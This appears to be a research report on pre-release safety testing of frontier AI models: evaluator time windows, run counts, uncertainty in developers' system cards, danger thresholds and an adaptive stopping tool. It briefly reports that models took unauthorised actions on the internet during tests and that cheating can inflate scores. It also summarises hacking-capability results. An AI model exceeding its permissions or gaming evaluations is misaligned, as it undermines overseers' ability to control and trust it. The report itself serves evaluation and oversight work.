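| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | UK AI Security Institute | 8 days |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | UK AI Security Institute | 3 working days |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | SecureBio, which tests for biological risks | 8 days |

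OpenAI started recruiting outside experts about seven months before it released GPT-4 in March 2023. By early 2025, METR was getting a week to test a model before release. It got longer with o3, but still described the time as "only three weeks". The table can't show whether testing periods are getting shorter across the industry, because developers often don't disclose them and the evaluators listed do different kinds of work.

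Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, received a first version of Claude Opus 4.6 on 24 January and a second on 26 January, less than two weeks before Anthropic released the model on 5 February. Apollo gave no formal assessment because it expected that the experiments it needed would take significant time to develop.

Other evaluators report results from whatever tests they can finish. METR tested an early version of Claude Mythos Preview on automated AI research before Anthropic announced the model in April 2026. *METR*, a short profile of the organisation, describes an unpublished machine-learning task in which the model rediscovered four of five key insights, compared with two of five for Claude Opus 4.6. If the six discoveries had been distributed at random across the two models' ten chances, Mythos Preview would have made at least four of them 26% of the time.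 The insights also all belong to one task. METR learned more from how the model worked. The model judged ideas poorly, tested its hypotheses too little and drew overconfident conclusions.

Evaluators sometimes get no time to test a model before its release. The UK AI Security Institute tested GPT-6 Astra before its release, but ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* reports that Anthropic did not give the institute early access to Claude Mythos 5.1. This was the first time Anthropic had left the institute out of its pre-release testing.

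### Fifteen working days

Suppose an evaluator has 15 working days, about what METR had with GPT-5. METR doesn't say how long each stage takes, but the following times add up to ten working days, the top of its range of one to two weeks:

- two days for access and debugging
- three days for elicitation
- one day for a round of about 1,000 runs
- one day for a restart
- three days for checks and human review

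Everything except the round takes nine days, which leaves six days for runs. The evaluator could do six rounds one after another and review them together at the end. But that review would cover 6,000 runs, so finishing it in three days would require more reviewers.

If the evaluator instead reviews each round before starting the next, a round takes four days. Setup, elicitation and the restart use six of the 15 days, and the remaining nine are enough for two rounds.

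| Working days | Rounds with one review at the end | Rounds with a review after each |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1 | 1 |
| 15 | 6 | 2 |
| 20 | 11 | 3 |
| 42 (about 60 calendar days) | 33 | 9 |

Two rounds with a review in between are usually more useful than six rounds without one. Six rounds would raise the runs per task from six to 36, but in the earlier example with 30 tasks, this reduces the standard error only from 7.8 points to 7.5. A review allows the evaluator to find problems, such as a token budget that was too small or a scorer that rejected correct answers, and fix them before the second round.

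Five working days isn't enough time for even one round, so evaluators with a week skip or shorten some stages. If they cut elicitation, the score is likely to be too low, and if they cut the review, cheating may make it too high.

### What parallel running can and cannot speed up

METR can finish 1,000 runs in a day only by doing many at once. A round takes at least as long as the larger of these two numbers:

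- the length of the longest run
- the total length of all runs, divided by the number that can go on at once

If 1,000 runs average two hours each, they take 2,000 hours one after another, or 20 hours with 100 running at once. If the longest run also takes 20 hours, adding more machines won't finish the tests any sooner.

Running a task 12 times in parallel avoids the extra time of repeating it, but doesn't shorten any single run. GPT-6 Astra's median run on the Zero Energy network took 42.6 hours. With two days for each round and two for a restart, the 15-day window has room for only one reviewed round.

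A very short testing window may not leave time to repeat a run that crashes. Three working days give at most 72 hours, even with overnight testing. If a 42.6-hour run crashes after 30 hours, the remaining 42 hours are too few to repeat it.

Extra machines can't shorten elicitation much, because staff have to see how one scaffold fails before they can improve it. Extra reviewers shorten the review, but METR says it has limited capacity and skips some releases. By May 2026 it had not published a time horizon for Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 or GPT-5.5.

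### When the model changes during testing

Developers often keep training a model while outsiders test it, so the saved version, or checkpoint, that an evaluator tests may not be the one the company releases. METR tested an earlier checkpoint of GPT-4.5, and SecureBio tested two checkpoints of GPT-5.5 in eight days. For GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI gave METR the final checkpoint and a "railfree" version that presumably lacked some safeguards.

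A new checkpoint can make earlier results obsolete. No model broke into the Cooling Tower network until the newer version of Claude Mythos Preview did. An institute that had tested only the early version could have truthfully reported that no model could complete that attack, but this would have been wrong about the newer version.

Replacing the checkpoint during testing reduces the sample for the final version. Suppose an evaluator has time for ten runs at one task, and the developer supplies a new checkpoint after five. If all ten runs fail, the 95% upper bound on the final version's success rate is 45%, because only five of the runs used that version. If all ten had used it and failed, the bound would have been 26%.

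The evaluator could rerun some tasks on the final checkpoint to see whether the old results still hold, but a small check can miss a large change. With 30 tasks, one run of each checkpoint per task and a run-to-run variance of 1/6, the smallest change the evaluator could reliably detect is about 30 percentage points by Miller's formula. With six runs of each checkpoint per task, it is about 12 points. Both figures assume that the new training changed the success rate by the same amount on every task, so the real limits are higher.

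If developers give evaluators an early checkpoint, there is more time for testing, but the checkpoint may differ from the released model. If they wait for the final checkpoint, the results apply to the released model, but each day of testing may delay the release.

*Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) proposes a waiting period tied to an exact checkpoint. The developer would send an auditor a hash, a short fingerprint calculated from the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts). Staff could then use that checkpoint only for safety testing for a fixed number of days, at first 10 and perhaps rising to 90. Any further training would change the weights and therefore the hash, so a company could not test one version and use another.

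Developers could keep training during the wait and submit new checkpoints as they went. annawang decided against blocking further training because that would give developers a reason to submit fewer checkpoints. The rule's weak point is deciding which models it covers, since a model would have to wait only if it were substantially more capable than the last one to complete its wait, and showing that requires separate tests.

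### Twenty working days in Europe

The European Union's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI has the clearest published figure for testing time. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models* quotes the code's Appendix 3.4, which says that "at least 20 business days is appropriate for most systemic risks" and evaluation methods. AEF-1, a standard for outside evaluations, also says that at least 20 business days are often necessary for substantially new systems.

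In the calendar example, 20 days are enough for three reviewed rounds. That seems a reasonable minimum, since the first round often reveals faults and a second may be needed to repair them. Only GPT-5's window in the table of releases came close. METR received its first checkpoint on 10 July 2025, four weeks before the release, and shared preliminary results on 1 August. The window for Claude Opus 4.6 was three working days, less than a sixth of the Code's figure.

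The Code says "most", which leaves room for shorter tests. A week may be plenty of time to rerun an established set of short questions, but it is much too short to design new experiments, as Apollo found.

### Waiting before internal use

Testing a model before its public release can be too late to prevent harm inside the company, where staff may already be using it. Anthropic began using Claude Mythos Preview internally on 24 February 2026, well before the public announcement, after testing its alignment for 24 hours. OpenAI now has an alignment evaluation that can block a model's internal use, and has applied it to GPT-6 Astra.

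In November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed a much longer wait as part of a law for leading AI companies (quoted in Lifland 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*). A company would have to wait an initial 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable new model to improve the abilities of later ones, and a government agency could lengthen that period.

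Anthropic has adopted a 14-day delay, and The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that it could grow over time. According to Parekh (2026), in *AI*, the company can still use the model for safety and security work during the delay, which Amodei describes as an experiment rather than a permanent commitment.

These waits are mainly meant to slow AI's contribution to its own improvement. They provide time for testing only if evaluators get the model at the start. Fourteen calendar days contain ten working days, which in the calendar example is enough for one reviewed round and no further corrections. Sixty days would be enough for about nine, or for building new tasks if the existing ones prove too easy.

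### What a delay costs

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) wants companies to slow down but not stop entirely. He opposes a full stop partly because AI could bring large benefits in medicine and other fields, and partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. Parekh reports that Amodei thinks only a few months usually separate the leading American companies, and that their lead over China seldom exceeds six to twelve months. A company that waits alone could therefore lose much of its lead.

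If a company holds back a finished model for 20 working days (about 28 calendar days) while its competitors continue, the time horizons of the competitors' models would grow by about 19%, based on METR's doubling time of 3.6 months. Over 90 days, they would grow by about 77%.

Amodei's proposal would be less of a burden than this, since it restricts only one use of the model and would apply to every leading company. Lifland, of the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI progress, estimates that a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and the 14-day wait by about two weeks. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, calculate delays of 126 and 37 days for a later milestone, superintelligence. The delays are short because researchers can keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse.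 The two analyses use the same forecasting model, so their agreement adds little evidence, and Lifland describes his figures as highly uncertain.

Both analyses treat these delays as too short to make AI safe, so people who fear the technology or fear losing the race can interpret the same numbers in opposite ways. But a few weeks would make a large difference to testing, because an evaluator who gets 20 working days instead of five can do three reviewed rounds instead of none.

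Testing also doesn't have to delay a release by its full length. OpenAI spent several weeks looking for weaknesses in GPT-5.6 Sol's safeguards, and outside evaluators can work during such a period. At the US government's request, the company then offered the model to a small group of partners before releasing it more widely, and continued testing in the meantime. A limited release like this gives evaluators more time with a model close to the final version, although some outsiders may already have access to a dangerous ability.

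### Longer windows or continuing access

Anthropic argues that single evaluations are useful but that sustained collaboration lets outside teams understand a system deeply and find more complex weaknesses. When it worked with the British and American government institutes, the teams sometimes communicated daily. The testers could also see the scores produced by the programs that detect misuse, which helped them refine their attacks.

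In the calendar example, an evaluator who already has a working connection and a suitable scaffold could save up to five working days on each new checkpoint. In a five-day window, this evaluator could finish one reviewed round, with time for a restart, while a newcomer could finish none. In 15 days, the evaluator could finish three rounds to the newcomer's two. The real saving would be smaller, because a new model usually needs some elicitation of its own.

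Continuing access also lets evaluators spread their work over the months of training and build new tasks before they need them. Amodei wants evaluators inside every leading company with roughly the same access as employees, and Anthropic has begun working with some evaluators.

However, a developer can withdraw access that no law requires. Captain Compliance's *Anthropic Resumes External AI Cybersecurity Testing After Claude Incidents* reports that Anthropic temporarily stopped outside cybersecurity tests of unreleased models in the summer of 2026, after its models had taken unauthorised actions on the internet during tests. Anthropic had good safety reasons for the pause, but it left outsiders unable to test some of the most important abilities. According to eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*, the British institute had earlier worked unusually closely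 with Anthropic, but it did not get Mythos 5.1 before the release.

Evaluators who depend on a company for access may also be less free to criticise it. OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's report on GPT-5.6 Sol before METR could publish it.

Continuing access probably helps an evaluator more than starting from nothing each time with an extra week or two. But the evaluator still needs a minimum window for the final checkpoint, because even months of work on earlier versions don't show what the last weeks of training changed. With the times in the calendar example, an evaluator who is already set up would need five working days for that last check, and more if single runs take longer than a day.

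## What developers' release reports say about sample size and uncertainty

When developers release a strong new model, they usually publish a report on their tests, often called a system card, and state whether the model has crossed any of their danger thresholds. Outsiders seldom have time to repeat the tests before release, so readers depend on what the developer chooses to report. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, published in September, gives the number of tasks in each of its four hacking tests but the number of runs per task for only two. It gives no uncertainty interval for any of the four tests.

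Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are the same model with different safeguards. Anthropic ran the hacking tests on Mythos 5.1 with the safeguards off to measure what the underlying model can do.

### Five tests of Claude Mythos 5.1

The table covers the four hacking tests and one biology test.

| Test | Tasks | Runs per task | Limit per run | Result | Interval | Anthropic's conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
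| ExploitBench: attack known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine | 41 | 5 in each of two set-ups | 300 turns | Mean of 11.80 or 12.61 stages out of 16; 222 full exploits in 410 runs | Not stated | Far ahead of Claude Opus 5 |
| OSS-Fuzz: find and exploit new flaws in open-source software | About 830 | Not stated | Not stated | Some success in 78.7% of runs; top score on 17 targets | Not stated | Better than Claude Mythos 5 at exploiting flaws, about equal at finding them |
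| Firefox 147: turn known crashes into exploits | 50 | 5 | Not stated | 245 full exploits in 250 runs | Not stated | Better than Mythos 5 |
| ExploitGym: turn known flaws into exploits | 869 | Not stated | 2 or 6 hours | Number of successful exploits | Not stated | Better than Mythos 5 |
| Virus shells: predict which altered shells will form properly | 1, in five versions | 8 for each version | 2 million tokens | Prediction scores of all eight runs | Spread of runs shown | Passes the mark for "notable capability" |

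On ExploitBench, Mythos 5.1 took full control in 54% of 410 runs. If the runs were independent, the 95% interval would be plus or minus about 5 points. But the runs cover only 41 flaws, and if the model always succeeded on some flaws and always failed on the rest, the interval would be plus or minus about 15 points. The actual margin lies between these, and readers would need the results for each flaw to calculate it.

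The 250 Firefox runs may provide even less independent evidence. Each run starts from one of 50 kinds of crash, but the agent can look through all of them and choose the most promising. Many of the 245 successes could therefore use the same few flaws. The usual interval for 245 out of 250 is 95% to 99%. This range fairly describes how reliably the agent succeeds in this set-up, but not how often it could exploit a new flaw in Firefox. The test also leaves out the browser's own sandbox and other defences.

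Anthropic calls the 17 top scores on OSS-Fuzz a step up from Mythos 5, which had 13, and Opus 5, which had 4. The evidence for the two comparisons is very different. If 30 top scores fell at random between two equally good models, one named in advance would get at least 17 of them 29% of the time. For 17 against 4, the chance is 0.4%. So the lead over Opus 5 is almost certainly real, but the lead over Mythos 5 could easily be luck. (Both calculations assume one run per target and unrelated targets.)

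The virus test is the best reported of the five. To pass, the model's average score had to beat that of an existing program for analysing proteins, without the model using any such program. Readers can also see all eight runs. Anthropic treats a pass as necessary but not sufficient for dangerous ability, which limits how much depends on the result.

### Means, best runs and repeated attempts

The choice of statistic can change the conclusion drawn from the same runs. In the Firefox test, Mythos 5 gained at least partial control in 90.0% of runs and Opus 5 in 87.2%, so the two models are nearly equal by that measure. But Mythos 5 built a full exploit in 88.4% of runs and Opus 5 in 52.4%.

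A mean describes what to expect from a typical run, while the best result tends to improve with the number of runs. Pass@k, the chance of at least one success in k runs, also rises with k. For an agent that succeeds 10% of the time, pass@k is 27% with three runs, 65% with ten and 96% with thirty. A developer that reports the best of ten runs for its new model and the best of three for the old one could show a large improvement even if the models were identical.

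One of Anthropic's measures on ExploitBench is the share of stages the model reached in three runs chosen at random from the five. An earlier Anthropic account of the test describes three runs per set-up, so Anthropic probably used three of the five to keep new results comparable with old ones.

OpenAI's results for GPT-6 Astra include both kinds of score. noze's *GPT-6 Astra* gives the figures for SRE-Bench, which tests whether a model can work out what a compiled program does without seeing its source code. The last row shows what the four-attempt score would be if every task were equally hard for the model.

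| Score on SRE-Bench | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Solved on the first attempt | 55.9% | 88.0% |
| Solved within four attempts | 68.7% | 99.2% |
| Expected within four if all tasks were equally hard | 96.2% | 99.98% |

Astra fails about a quarter as often as Sol on a single attempt, and about one fortieth as often when each has four attempts. Retrying helps Sol little because it cannot do many of the tasks, whereas most of Astra's failures are on tasks it can do. Astra's 99.2% success rate with four attempts is more relevant for judging danger.

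Averages from outside testers need the same care. Irregular found that Astra succeeded 52% of the time on short challenges about evading detection and Sol 51%, and described the two as essentially unchanged. That is a reasonable reading of a one-point gap, but readers would need the sample size and an interval to judge whether the test could have detected a ten-point gap.

### A capability index with fewer tests behind it

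Anthropic also combines many benchmarks into one number, the Anthropic ECI, its version of an index from the research group Epoch AI. It uses the Anthropic ECI to judge whether AI progress is speeding up, which is part of one of its danger thresholds.

| Model | Number of benchmarks | Index | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 97 | 159.46 | 156.30 to 165.46 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 64 | 160.73 | 157.35 to 167.11 |
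| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 46 | 161.98 | 158.20 to 169.00 |

Anthropic fixes the scale by giving Claude Sonnet 3.5, from June 2024, a score of 130. The index has therefore risen 32 points in 27 months, or about 14 a year. The interval for Mythos 5.1 is nearly 11 points wide, equal to about nine months of progress at that rate.

Even that interval is probably too narrow. To calculate it, Anthropic refits the index 100 times, each time with a random 80% of the benchmarks, and takes the middle 95% of the results. Any two of these samples share most of their benchmarks, so they differ less than two fresh sets would. For a simple average, the spread between samples that each contain a share f of the data, as a fraction of the true standard error, is:

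√((1 − f)/f)

When f is 0.8, this equals one half, so the interval would need to be twice as wide. The index is more complicated than an average, but it has the same problem.

Anthropic placed an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.8, on the index using 11 evaluations instead of 25. If each evaluation adds its own independent error, using 11 makes the standard error about 50% larger. The choice of evaluations also matters, because a model that happens to be good at those 11 will score too high.

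The comparison between models is more precise than the overlapping intervals imply. All three intervals reach about twice as far above the estimate as below it, which suggests that much of the error comes from the scale and shifts every model's estimate in the same direction. Subtracting one model's score from another's cancels this shared error, as it does when two agents attempt the same tasks. Anthropic's argument depends on the difference between models, so it could report an interval for that difference.

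Anthropic concludes from the index that Claude Mythos Preview, announced in April, was a single jump and that progress has since continued at its old pace. The data fit that account, but five months is a short time to detect a change in pace. If the pace had doubled in April, the index would have been about 6 points higher by September, which is less than the gap between the Mythos 5.1 estimate and the top of its interval.

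### One success, or thirty failures

Testers need only one valid success to show that an ability exists. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that GPT-5.5 took over the simulated network The Last Ones in 2 of 10 attempts, while the AI Security Institute's own later comparison gives 3 of 10. Either count shows that GPT-5.5 can take over that network, but the difference affects estimates of its success rate.

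Which successes count as valid depends on the question being asked. In ExploitGym, agents sometimes break in through a different flaw from the one they were given. Anthropic leaves those cases out, which makes sense when testing whether an agent can exploit a particular flaw. But someone assessing danger should count them, because the agent still broke in. The model being tested also judges which flaw the agent used, so changing the model changes the judge too.

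It takes far more runs to show that an agent lacks an ability than to show that it has one. The table gives the chance that an agent with the ability fails every run.

| True success rate | All 5 runs fail | All 10 runs fail | All 30 runs fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 95% | 90% | 74% |
| 10% | 59% | 35% | 4% |
| 30% | 17% | 3% | Less than 0.01% |

Five runs are more likely than not to miss an ability that appears in 10% of runs. If an agent had a 10% chance per run of exploiting each of ExploitBench's 41 flaws, it would still seem unable to exploit about 14 of them after ten runs at each. But about 41 of the 410 runs would succeed, which would easily show that the agent can write exploits. A broad test is therefore good at detecting a general skill, even when it has too few runs to show which particular attacks are possible.

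Some tests can't set an upper bound on a model's ability because the model does too well on them. METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, hoping to get such a bound quickly. The model solved some tasks that no public model had solved before, and METR concluded that it would need to build harder ones to find a limit.

A week after publishing the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI added a warning about its tests of whether models behave as intended. It said that observing no failures does not establish reliability across settings. By the same reasoning, a model that never succeeds at a dangerous task in testing may still be able to do it.

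### From scores to thresholds

Developers define their danger thresholds in words rather than test scores. Anthropic's upper tier for hacking describes a model that can run whole operations by itself, invent new methods of attack and adapt to keep its access. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) likewise identifies levels of ability at which a model could pose severe risks without extra safeguards, and calls for procedures to detect when a model reaches them. Someone has to judge whether a model's test scores mean that it fits such a description.

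With few runs, the decision depends heavily on what the experts believed beforehand. Suppose a model either lacks an ability entirely or succeeds in 10% of runs. The table shows how likely the model is to have the ability after a series of failed runs, for two starting beliefs.

| Failed runs | Experts began at 50% | Experts began at 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 37% | 6% |
| 10 | 26% | 4% |
| 30 | 4% | 0.5% |

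After five failed runs, the two groups of experts still disagree by a factor of six and neither has changed its mind much, so a developer that relies on five failed runs is relying mostly on what its experts already believed. Thirty failed runs would reassure even the more worried group.

Anthropic's policy sets two alternative conditions for automated AI research: either the model can replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or AI progress accelerates dramatically for reasons that probably involve automation. Anthropic did not run its older automated research tests on Mythos 5.1, because recent models had already beaten the best human results on many of them. The most important evidence was that staff had used the model extensively in their own work and did not find it close to replacing them.

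Anthropic does set a numerical threshold for one test, CoBench. In CoBench, a model has to find the causes of problems that Anthropic's engineers really solved, using the code, logs and messages available at the time. Anthropic thinks a model that could replace its researchers would score at least 85%, and counts the lower score of Mythos 5.1 as evidence that it cannot. Mythos 5.1 also scored slightly worse than Opus 5, but Anthropic suspects that this result is an artefact, since staff find the newer model somewhat more useful. Anthropic may well be right, but it gave its staff's impression more weight than the test result. Its reported explanation is that Mythos 5.1 tends to investigate for less time, which it could check by running the test with different settings.

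Daily use covers hundreds of different jobs, a much broader sample than a benchmark's few dozen prepared tasks. But people are poor at judging how much a model helps them. When Anthropic surveyed technical staff about Claude Mythos Preview, they reported an average productivity gain of about fourfold, while the company estimated that the speed of overall progress had less than doubled. METR suspects the staff's figures were too high.

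Outside experts can correct for some of this, but they often work from small samples too. METR had ten working days with Mythos 5.1 and used three tests, plus scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire and an interview with an Anthropic researcher. The model did particularly well on Budget NanoGPT Speedrun, a contest to train a small language model quickly, but was below expert level on the two tests that needed more judgement. METR thought Anthropic might have trained its models on similar contests.

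METR (2026) concluded that the next model, Claude Mythos 5.2, was a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers. The main evidence was the same speedrun and information from Anthropic. The speedrun can only show improvement at that one task, so the wider conclusion depends mostly on how much readers trust Anthropic's information. Anthropic also had the chance to edit METR's summary before METR approved the final text.

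### How Anthropic decided about Mythos 5.2

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, complains that Anthropic gathers a lot of data and then decides by "vibes" whether a model has crossed a threshold. He thinks most of the decisions are good, but objects that nobody outside the company can tell what results would have changed them.

In the biology tests of Mythos 5.2, teams had 16 hours to plan a difficult project with the model's help. In one scenario, 13 of the 16 participants said they could not have done it in that time without the model. Graders estimated that reproducing the work without the model would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Claude Opus 5.5. Yet no plan scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and Anthropic kept the model below its higher biology threshold. Mowshowitz agrees with the decision but asks what number would have changed it. With only 16 participants,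 the 95% confidence interval for the share who said they needed the model is 57% to 93%, so any cutoff would have to allow for large chance variation.

He disagrees with Anthropic's decision about AI research. The company had said of Mythos 5.1 that it saw no sustained doubling in the pace of progress because of AI. In November METR estimated the acceleration inside Anthropic at about 1.9 times, and possibly as much as 3. Because the range extends well above 2, this is very weak evidence that the true figure is below 2, even if METR and Anthropic were measuring the same thing. In its amended securities filing of 10 November, Anthropic said it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It based this on what it expected from future models and on its overall rate of progress, not on the test scores of its current models.

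### What a safety margin buys

Developers can allow for small samples by adding safeguards before a model's score reaches the level considered dangerous. Suppose a model is dangerous if it succeeds at least half the time, and the developer adds safeguards once the number of successes reaches a trigger. The table shows how often the developer would fail to add safeguards to a model with a true success rate of 50%, and how often it would add them to one with a true rate of 20%.

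| Runs | Trigger | Misses the 50% model | Restricts the 20% model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 successes | 38% | 3% |
| 10 | 3 successes | 5% | 32% |
| 40 | 16 successes | 8% | 0.3% |

With ten runs, a lower trigger prevents most of the misses but restricts many harmless models. With 40 runs, the developer can avoid both kinds of mistake fairly well. The margin created by a lower trigger is therefore a substitute for a larger sample, but it can keep users from models they could have used safely.

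Anthropic leaves margins of this kind. It placed Mythos 5.1 in the lower of its two hacking tiers but still added safeguards to the public version, accepting that they block some harmless requests. It also gave the model stronger biology safeguards than weaker models have, although it judged that the model had not crossed the higher threshold.

OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) describes how a few days of internal tests, together with expert assessments, led the company to conclude that it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra. This puts the burden of proof in the right place for a small sample. If a developer has to show that an ability is absent before it can relax, a lack of runs leads to more caution, rather than the reduced caution that would follow if it had to show the ability was present before acting.

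Developers don't always apply the same standard to worrying and reassuring results. In a test of online influence campaigns, a version of Mythos 5.1 without safeguards scored within the range for Anthropic's higher tier of harmful manipulation. Anthropic classified the result as inconclusive because models now score near the top of the test and the people they try to persuade are simulated. Those are good reasons for doubt, but they would apply equally to a low score.

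No margin for chance covers an error in the test itself, such as a token budget too small for any run to succeed.

### What reporting standards can fix

STREAM, a 2025 reporting standard that began with chemical and biological tests, calls for developers to publish sample sizes and measures of uncertainty. Without them, readers cannot tell that the OSS-Fuzz lead over Opus 5 is solid but the lead over Mythos 5 is doubtful. Reporting them takes almost no extra work, since the developer has already done the runs.

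The main objection is that chance is often not the largest source of error, and a narrow interval can make a poor test look precise. For example, noze reports that Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench but only 39.0% on a version dated June to August 2026, which presumably contains newer flaws. Readers could not have predicted the second score from an interval around the first. Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol scored similarly on Irregular's short network-attack challenges, averaging 100% and 94%, yet on Zero Energy Astra succeeded in every completed run and Sol in none. Irregular also saw no successful attacks by Astra on fully hardened targets, so readers who had only Irregular's results would probably have expected Astra to fail on Zero Energy.

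Elicitation can matter as much. In ExploitBench's second set-up, the scaffold prompted the model to keep trying whenever it stopped early, which raised the average from 11.80 stages to 12.61. A comparison between companies can include many such differences. On ExploitGym, noze lists 42.4% for Astra and 30.4% for Fable 5.1. With 869 tasks, chance alone is very unlikely to explain the 12-point gap, but time limits, scaffolds and judges could account for part of it.

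Despite this objection, developers should still report an interval, but they also need to state which sources of error it covers, describe the elicitation, and give the share of failed runs that ran out of time or tokens. Outsiders can then check the reports for gaps, as the Norwegian research institute Simula has begun to do. Its *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* compares that system card with four earlier ones from Anthropic and with others from OpenAI and Google, to assess how transparent and verifiable they are. A review like this can find a missing sample size, but reviewers would need access to the tasks and the records of the runs to judge whether the tasks were hard enough.

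## Getting more from fewer runs: adaptive stopping and richer scoring

Testers who can't afford more runs can choose more carefully which ones to make, and can record more from each than whether it passed or failed. Most tests run every task the same number of times, even when the first few runs have already settled the result. In August 2026 the UK AI Security Institute released optstop, a free tool that skips these unneeded runs so testers can spend the money where results are still uncertain.

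### How optstop decides to stop

Pilditch (2026), in *Knowing When to Stop*, explains the method. The tester sorts the tasks into groups, usually one model on one benchmark, and chooses how precise the results must be. The tool then repeats a loop:

- the agent does a batch of runs, in random order
- a statistical model updates the estimated success rate for each task and each group
- the tool skips the remaining runs of any task or group whose estimate is precise enough, or has stopped getting more precise
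- the agent continues with the others until it has used all the planned runs

The tool measures precision by the width of a credible interval, a range that contains the true value with a stated probability, given the data and some starting assumptions. The default probability is 97%, and Pilditch's main tests used a target width of 5 percentage points.

The statistical model is hierarchical, which means that it lets tasks in a group have different success rates but assumes that those rates come from a common distribution. If θᵢ is the agent's success rate on task i:

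log(θᵢ / (1 − θᵢ)) = μ + σzᵢ

Here μ is the typical level for the group, σ is how much the tasks differ, and zᵢ is where task i falls within that spread. The model estimates all of these together, so runs on one task also inform the estimates for the others. The group's score is the average of θᵢ over its tasks.

Stopping early is most dangerous when an agent rarely succeeds, because optstop might stop just before the first success. When the estimated success rate is below 1%, optstop multiplies the interval's width by five before comparing it with the target. In a simulation with a success rate of 0.65%, optstop stopped after 120 runs without this safeguard and estimated 2.7%. With the safeguard, it made 910 runs and estimated 0.8%.

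However, the safeguard in that simulation applied to estimates below 10%, while the default threshold is 1%. The premature estimate was 2.7%, so the default setting might not have prevented it.

### Six runs at each of three tasks

Suppose an agent attempts three tasks six times each. It solves the first every time, the second three times and the third never. For a single task with s successes in n runs, optstop uses a beta distribution, a standard way to describe uncertainty about a success rate, with these two parameters:

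α = s + max(w × s/n, 0.5)

β = (n − s) + max(w × (n − s)/n, 0.5)

The weight w is 2e^(−n/10), so the starting assumptions matter less as runs accumulate. For a task with no successes, the weight decays five times more slowly. The table shows what happens if the tester accepts an interval 40 points wide for each task.

| Result | 97% interval | Width | Width after the safeguard | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
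| 6 of 6 | 65% to 100% | 35 points | 35 points | Stop |
| 3 of 6 | 14% to 86% | 71 points | 71 points | Continue |
| 0 of 6 | 0% to 32% | 32 points | 162 points | Continue |

If the agent keeps solving the second task half the time, the tool will stop after 28 runs. It will stop on the third task after 35 straight failures.

With a target of 5 points instead of 40, even the first task would need 58 successes in a row. In a test with ten repeats, no single pass-or-fail task could reach that target, so the savings have to come from stopping whole groups.

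### Nine tests on short questions

Pilditch tested optstop in nine settings, each with about 200 tasks and ten runs per task. The tool recorded when it would have stopped but let every run go ahead, so Pilditch could compare the result at that point with the full result.

| Scoring | Tasks | Models | Planned runs saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass or fail | Mathematics, science and general-knowledge questions | GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o | 59 to 84% |
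| Grades from 0 to 10 | Writing | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 57 to 92% |
| Continuous scores | Writing | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 93 to 97% |

The shortened scores differed from the full ones by 0.6 points on average and by 2.2 at most. Pilditch tested whether the two were equivalent within a small margin. They were in six settings, and the results were inconclusive in the other three. A combined analysis of all nine put the average effect of stopping early between −0.2 and +0.3 points. This is good evidence that optstop doesn't raise or lower scores in general, but weaker evidence about any one setting.

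The largest savings came partly from skipping some tasks altogether. In one setting, the tool ended the test after the agent had attempted 54 of the 200 tasks once each. Skipping tasks does little harm when they are much alike, but a safety tester may care about a particular attack among the 146 tasks that the agent never tried.

The intervals can also be too narrow. In simulations with ten runs per task, intervals that should have contained the true success rate 94% of the time did so only about 80% of the time. This is probably mostly because the simulation compared the intervals with the average for a wide population of tasks, while optstop's group score is the average for the tasks in the test. The choice of tasks doubles the variance in this simulation, and ignoring that extra variance would lower the coverage from 94% to about 82%. A narrow interval from optstop therefore applies only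 to the agent's performance on the tasks in the test.

### Ten to thirty long tasks

None of the nine settings involved agents working on long tasks, and savings of that size are unlikely to carry over to such tasks. In one test with a target of 5 points, optstop needed 238 runs before it could stop a pass-or-fail group, even though the model answered nearly every question correctly. A suite of 30 tasks with six runs each has only 180 runs.

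In the earlier example with 30 tasks, 180 runs give a 97% interval about 9 points wide if only those tasks matter. Narrowing it to 5 points would take about 630 runs, so the tool would use the whole budget. A target of 10 points would take about 157 runs, 13% fewer than the full 180.

AISI's *Optimal stopping* similarly notes that shorter tests may save a smaller share of runs, but each skipped run can be worth a lot of money. At PaperBench prices, skipping the 23 runs in this example would save about $10,700.

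Long runs also make it harder to stop in time. According to AISI's *Early Stopping*, the institute's testing software checks before each run whether to skip it, so optstop saves whole runs rather than parts of runs. In one test, optstop signalled a stop after 247 runs, but 12 more were already under way, bringing the total to 259. Twelve extra answers to short questions cost little, but 12 extra attacks on Zero Energy by GPT-6.2 Astra would cost about $2,000. A tester could avoid this by running fewer attempts at once, but the test would take longer, which is a problem when the release is two weeks away.

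Another risk is that optstop treats repeated runs as independent. Buran and Čadek warn that the extra spread they found in agents' results affects adaptive testing as well as comparisons. If repeated runs provide less information than independent runs would, optstop will stop too early.

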